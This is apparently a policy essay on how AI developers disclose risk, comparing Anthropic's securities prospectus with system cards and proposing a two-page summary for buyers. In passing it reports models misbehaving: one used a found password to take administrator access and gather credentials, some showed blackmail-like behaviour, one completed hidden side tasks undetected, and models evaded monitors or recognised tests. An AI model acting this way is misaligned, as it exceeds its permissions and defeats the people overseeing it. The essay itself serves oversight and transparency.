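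The two statements about safeguards can both be true, because the jailbreaks people have found may all be milder. But someone who read only the prospectus might think the safeguards were useless. Two weeks after the filing, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and told customers about its "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". A procurement officer would need all three descriptions to judge the safeguards fairly.

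On misalignment, the card is more useful than the risk factors because it gives a rating, however vague, and refers readers to an argument for it. The phrase "could take harmful actions" would be true whether the chance were one in ten or one in a billion. Investors, however, get a better account of the break-ins. In one incident, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

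Anthropic is vaguest about the largest risk. It writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders such as researchers and regulators that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but it doesn't say there how likely it thinks such a catastrophe is. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. His estimate covers AI in general, and a company need not adopt its chief executive's personal forecasts. Even so, an investor who reads that "concerns have been raised" would probably picture a chance lower than one in ten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects to the same wording and thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company.

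### Different readers, different harms

Risk factors describe possible harm to shareholders. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business". A hospital would care more about the incident itself. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company writes little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already provide some of that information, though no regulator sets their format as the SEC does for a prospectus.

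Ball makes the related argument that AI companies' disclosures become more specific the further the reader is from the person who bears the risk. Ball chose six disclosures from the prospectus that would matter to users, parents or business customers, then looked for each on Anthropic's public pages. A disclosure scored 2 if the same fact appeared on a page that users normally reach, 1 if users got a weaker version or the fact was only on a research page, and 0 if it appeared only in the prospectus. Anthropic scored 6 out of 12. Only the warning that Claude can make things up scored 2.

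One person chose the six facts, and a detailed research post counted for no more than a vague help page. The general claim also seems too strong, because a system card contains far more detail about dangerous abilities than a prospectus does, and anyone can download it. Ball's result is better evidence about where customers look than about what Anthropic is willing to publish.

Some business risks in the prospectus matter to buyers as well, and a system card is a poor place to look for them:

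- Anthropic may run short of computing power and be unable to serve customers adequately. A hospital whose doctors rely on the model every morning needs a plan for that.
- The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and that Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. A federal contractor should take legal advice before building a product on Claude.
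- After a catastrophic AI incident, the insurance industry as a whole might not have the capacity to cover the losses. A vendor's promise to compensate its customers may be worth less than it looks.
- Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses data retention for Fable on page 49. A hospital would want to read that page before it sends the model any patient records.

### Who can sue

Investors who buy shares under a misleading prospectus can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They must show that the prospectus misstated a material fact or misled readers by omitting one. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. The State of AI, a news site, argued before the filing that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that a signed SEC document would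 change this. Mowshowitz's complaint about the wording fits that prediction.

The penalties for a misleading system card are much smaller. Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can bring a case over false statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law excuses statements a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A hospital that bought a product because of an error in the card can't recover its losses under that law. It would have to rely on its contract or general laws against deception, so important claims should be in the contract.

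Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors may also be able to sue over a misleading system card under the general rule against securities fraud. They would have to prove intent or recklessness, which is difficult. The threat of lawsuits could still make laboratories more careful about reassuring phrases, but it could also encourage their lawyers to add warnings until a system card reads like a list of risk factors.

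A company can be legally liable for a document whose accuracy no regulator has confirmed. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Claiming otherwise is a crime. SEC staff review such filings and can ask for changes, but they don't vouch for the contents. Laboratories could usefully print a similar notice on system cards, since a committee could easily mistake a legally required document for an officially approved one.

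### How much of it is boilerplate?

Mowshowitz calls filings of this kind "mostly repetitious boilerplate" but says some parts still count, and the research broadly supports that view. The case against the length of risk factors is strong. Companies have made the documents longer and less specific, investors overlook important changes, and a short version did not help people choose better funds. Risk factors are still worth reading, because specific and altered passages have given investors information that share prices did not yet reflect.

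Most of the sentences worth finding in Anthropic's filing are in the past tense. They report that people have got around safeguards, and that models have entered systems and shown behaviour resembling blackmail. An analyst could search for "have been" and read the surrounding paragraphs in well under an hour. That search would miss some important warnings, such as the one about computing power, so the two-page summary is still a sensible place to start.

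Versions of a prospectus are easier to compare than versions of a system card. Anthropic filed its third amendment on November 17, three weeks after the original. The SEC keeps every version in a free public database, so anyone can compare them to see which risks the company added, removed or reworded. When a laboratory replaces the PDF of a system card, a reader who didn't save the old one has to trust the change log.

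## What should a two-page summary for these readers contain?

A useful two-page summary needs seven entries: which version the developer tested and how it differs from the product, the main results as counts alongside a comparison, what nobody tested, how sure the developer is and why, what has changed, what would make the developer withdraw its conclusion, and what the buyer must test. None of the formats described below has all seven. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has enough information to complete two of the seven entries and part of three others.

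### What others have proposed

In 2024, *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, by Brooks, Huang and Mace, proposed a short card for politicians and officials. It would describe a model's purpose, training data, performance, known limitations, foreign competitors and likely effects on society. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, would write a template, and each agency would adapt it. Companies would take part voluntarily, though an agency could make the card a condition of a contract.

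This proposal would mainly change the vocabulary. For example, Brooks and colleagues rewrote part of Meta's card for Llama 3.1, replacing "auto-regressive language model" with an account of a program that predicts text from relationships between words. But their version leaves out that Meta gave the model extra training to make it more helpful and safe. It also adds that no human monitored the training, which isn't in the passages they quote. Someone technical has to check a plain version against the original.

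None of the six parts covers how sure the developer is, although another of their examples shows why that matters. The makers of LAION, a huge set of images used to train AI, used an AI model to find harmful images. In a check of 3,000 images, it correctly labelled only 4 of the 12 harmful ones. The card for a popular model trained on LAION warned that harmful content might remain but left out this result. With only 12 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%, but even 65% would worry a school.

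Plain words also don't help much if nobody outside the company can check the claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, make authors list each safety claim in a paper, its scope and the evidence needed to evaluate it. For a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, the evidence would be the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact model version. Authors would publish the evidence if that were safe, and otherwise show it to confidential reviewers. If they could do neither, the claim could appear only as background and could not support a conclusion such as "below threshold". The rule would apply to research papers, but a system card could follow it too.

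*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving customers a ready-made safety case for the underlying AI model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence under each claim. In the paper's example, an invented company makes robots for workplaces shared with people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. The company could fit the model's safety case into its own argument about the robots. Developers don't currently supply these safety cases. A hospital could use one in the same way if it had engineers to do this work, but many hospital committees don't have them.

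Other proposals aim to make models easier to compare. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that the system cards they collected averaged about 30,700 words, or more than two hours' reading at 240 words a minute. Laboratories also run different tests, or the same test with different settings. Their project, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, puts 28 models from nine laboratories into one trading-card layout. The layout makes comparison quick, but the GPT-6 Astra card begins with a capability score of 99, followed by results in reasoning and mathematics. A buyer would learn more from the card's short note that the model still left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes.

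Developers write summaries too. OpenAI publishes the seven-point safety overview from its Astra card as a separate page. Anthropic's Transparency Hub has a summary table for each model, but the capabilities entry for Claude Opus 4.7 only refers readers to section 8 of the system card.

### The seven entries

The summary should begin with the version the developer tested, its settings and filters, and any differences from the product on sale. Anthropic ran its agent tests of Opus 5.5 without filters, and a reader who doesn't know this could assume the results describe the product.

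The summary should give results as counts alongside a comparison, the format that helped readers of drug facts boxes choose better drugs. Anthropic already uses a count for performance when it reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded 39 times out of 40 at cutting the loading times of a web app. In the next paragraph, on safety, Anthropic gives no count and describes the model as "much less likely" than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse.

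The developer has to supply the comparison with earlier models, because readers can't safely make their own. OpenAI warns that scores in its older cards are generally not comparable with those in the Astra card, since its tests and scoring methods change. Even the developer's comparison can exaggerate the new model's improvement. OpenAI used attack prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models, and says those models' lower scores are therefore expected.

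The summary should state where the test questions came from, because their source can make one of two equally good models look much better. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail 20 of 1,000 questions, and 5 of the failures are the same. On a test made only of the old model's 20 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 75%.

Every developer should use the same fixed list of topics to report what nobody tested. A company choosing its own topics would have thousands to pick from and would be tempted to pick the harmless ones. Even regulated drug labels leave out important doubts. The list could include mistakes in ordinary work, languages other than English, very long sessions, and use under another company's instructions.

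Any word for risk needs the numerical range it stands for beside it, however wide. The developer should also grade its evidence. Anthropic does this when it reports that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which it calls "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. The summary could also use Vishwarupe and colleagues' categories to say who can check a claim: anyone, only a reviewer with private access, or nobody outside the company.

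The entry on changes should list differences from the previous model, corrections since publication, and tests the developer has dropped. Investors were slow to notice altered wording in company reports, so readers probably need changes pointed out to them. For example, OpenAI explains in the Astra card that it dropped two tests of prompt injection because recent models were scoring at or near the maximum.

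The withdrawal condition answers Mowshowitz's question about what number would have put Mythos 5.2 over the biology threshold. Each new model is a little more capable than the last, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden jump in advance. If a company names the decisive result beforehand, it can't easily explain that result away later. Anthropic's test for automated research, a sustained doubling in pace, is already close to this. A buyer's version should also include ordinary events, such as a new model version or the removal of a filter.

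The summary should end with what the buyer must test. However much Epic had improved the developer's page for its sepsis score, each hospital would still have needed to run its own test.

### GPT-6 Astra on two pages

The entries in the table below come from the September 29 version of OpenAI's card. "Empty" means the card's opening overview doesn't give the answer, even if a specialist could find part of it in a later chapter.

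| Entry | GPT-6 Astra | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tested version and product | OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks without the product's extra filters, so the product should be harder to misuse. Tests for users under 18 had their protections on. | Filled |
| Result: hidden instructions in material the model reads | About 2 in 1,000 simulated attacks succeeded, compared with 38 in 1,000 before. | Filled |
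| Result: serious misconduct in 54,000 simulated coding tasks | A monitor flagged it about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. | Count empty |
| Result: mistakes in ordinary work | OpenAI built its safety tests from difficult cases and warns that their error rates don't represent normal use. | Empty |
| What nobody tested | There is no list. OpenAI mostly studied whether the model can evade monitoring by telling it to do so, so much less is known about evasion without instructions. | Partly filled |
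| How sure, and why | Finding no failures in the alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and it may recognise tests. OpenAI gives 95% ranges for some jailbreak results but no probability of serious harm. | Partly filled |
| Who could check | The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and the testing company Gray Swan ran some tests. The overview names none of them. | Partly filled |
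| What changed | This is OpenAI's first model rated Critical for cybersecurity, and it is harder to monitor. OpenAI corrected its medical scores on September 22 and dropped two saturated tests. | Filled |
| What would withdraw the conclusion | No condition given. | Empty |
| What the buyer must test | No advice given. | Empty |

A hospital could use the second row when deciding whether to let a tool read referral letters. The rate is 2 in 1,000 attacks, not letters, and most letters contain no attack. The hospital should still limit what the tool can do after reading a letter, since attackers can repeat an attack that works.

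OpenAI could probably fill some of the gaps without new research. It must have counted the flags to report that they had halved. It also keeps measuring the safety of the model's responses after launch, so it may already have some figures for normal use. A withdrawal condition would be harder to supply because the company would first have to agree on one.

The page also needs an expiry condition. This one would lapse for any vendor that switched to GPT-6.2 Astra.

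### Objections

Many readers will read the summary and not the card. That is a drawback, but most of them would otherwise rely on an announcement or a news story. The summary itself has to include any fact that could reverse the decision, because leaving one behind a link is dangerous.

Barrett and colleagues use the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for the decision being made. "The model refuses nearly all harmful requests" may be true enough for an office that only drafts letters, but not for a police force. Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. A director who has to write "I don't know what the filters block" has a good reason to ask before voting.

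Developers will also try to make their models look good, and could choose the test with the largest improvement or compare the new model with a weak predecessor. Fixed headings would limit this, and an outside reviewer could choose one result on each page without telling the developer in advance. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect similar gaming of their own scheme, in which authors call evidence too sensitive to publish. Confidential reviewers could therefore overrule that choice.

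If every summary reported the same few tests, developers would train their models to do well on them. Someone would have to replace the tests regularly, and as Campsie and colleagues point out, harder replacements interrupt comparisons between releases. Running both the old and new tests for one release would help.

Lawyers may fill the summary with boilerplate, as they have done with risk factors. A system card summary could go further than the SEC's two-page limit and require each entry to contain a number, a date or a named test. That rule would exclude "Performance may vary" but could allow "Not tested in Spanish" if the developer named the test it had run only in English. A plain statement of fact is probably also safer in court than a vague reassurance.

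Legal risk is a bigger problem for the withdrawal condition. A company that names a result that would trigger withdrawal and then ignores it has given a future plaintiff useful evidence. Some companies would therefore leave the entry blank or choose a condition that no model is likely to meet. A buyer can ask about a blank entry but may need expert help to recognise an unrealistic condition.

The objection that one page can't serve three kinds of reader is largely right. Brooks and colleagues included foreign competitors because they were writing for policymakers, and a hospital has little use for that entry. Their idea of adapting a common template would work here. The first six entries can be the same for everyone, since they describe the model, and the last can differ:

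| Reader | What the last entry should ask for |
|---|---|
| Board | Management's answer on which vital work depends on the model, and what happens if it fails for a day |
| Hospital committee | A check of the tool's output on the hospital's own patients, repeated when the model changes |
| Procurement officer | A trial on the office's past cases, and a contract term that makes the supplier pass on corrections |

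A vendor that has built its product on someone else's model should correct the first six entries wherever its own filters or instructions make them inaccurate.

Better disclosure may not improve decisions; the short fund prospectus did not. Drug facts boxes did help, but their readers had two drugs to compare. A board that receives a single proposal, backed by management, has no alternative to compare it with. The summary would probably help most while a procurement officer still has several bids, or while a committee can still ask for a trial. Even if it changed no decisions, it would leave a record of what the decision-makers knew, which an auditor could use after a failure.

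### Testing the page before anyone adopts it

The first step is a comprehension study like those the FDA expects for over-the-counter drug labels, with a target for the share of readers who understand each entry. The study should include questions about the gaps, because a reader who sees "Empty" beside mistakes in ordinary work and concludes that the model makes none has seriously misread the summary.

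Recall alone is a weak test. Barrett and colleagues would have decision-makers show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They have designed tests of these abilities for their own example but have not yet tried them. To test prediction with the Astra page, an evaluator could ask readers what happens to the jailbreak results if a vendor removes OpenAI's extra filters. The published results stay the same because OpenAI tested without those filters, but the product loses their protection. To test revision, the evaluator could give readers the correction to the medical scores and ask whether they would still approve the tool.

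If readers also rate their confidence, the Brier score can show whether the page makes them surer without making them more accurate. For each answer, it is

(confidence − result)<sup>2</sup>

where confidence is between 0 and 1, and the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose two readers each get 7 of 10 questions right. One is 70% confident every time and averages 0.21. The other is 95% confident every time and averages 0.27. If the summary moved readers from the first pattern to the second, it would have done harm even though their marks were the same.

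Researchers could then run the experiment with a sound product and a flawed one, comparing the two-page summary with the developer's executive summary. They should add a group that reads a two-page summary written by people paid to make the flawed product look as good as possible without writing anything false. If those readers approve the flawed product more often than readers with no document, the headings give writers too much freedom to promote a flawed product.

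The last stage should involve real purchases. A group of public buyers could randomly assign the summary to half of its AI purchases for a year. It could then compare the two halves on how often officials questioned a caveat, ran a local test or changed a contract, and on how many serious problems occurred in the following year. Serious problems may be too rare for one group to detect a difference, so several groups would have to use the same definitions and pool their results.
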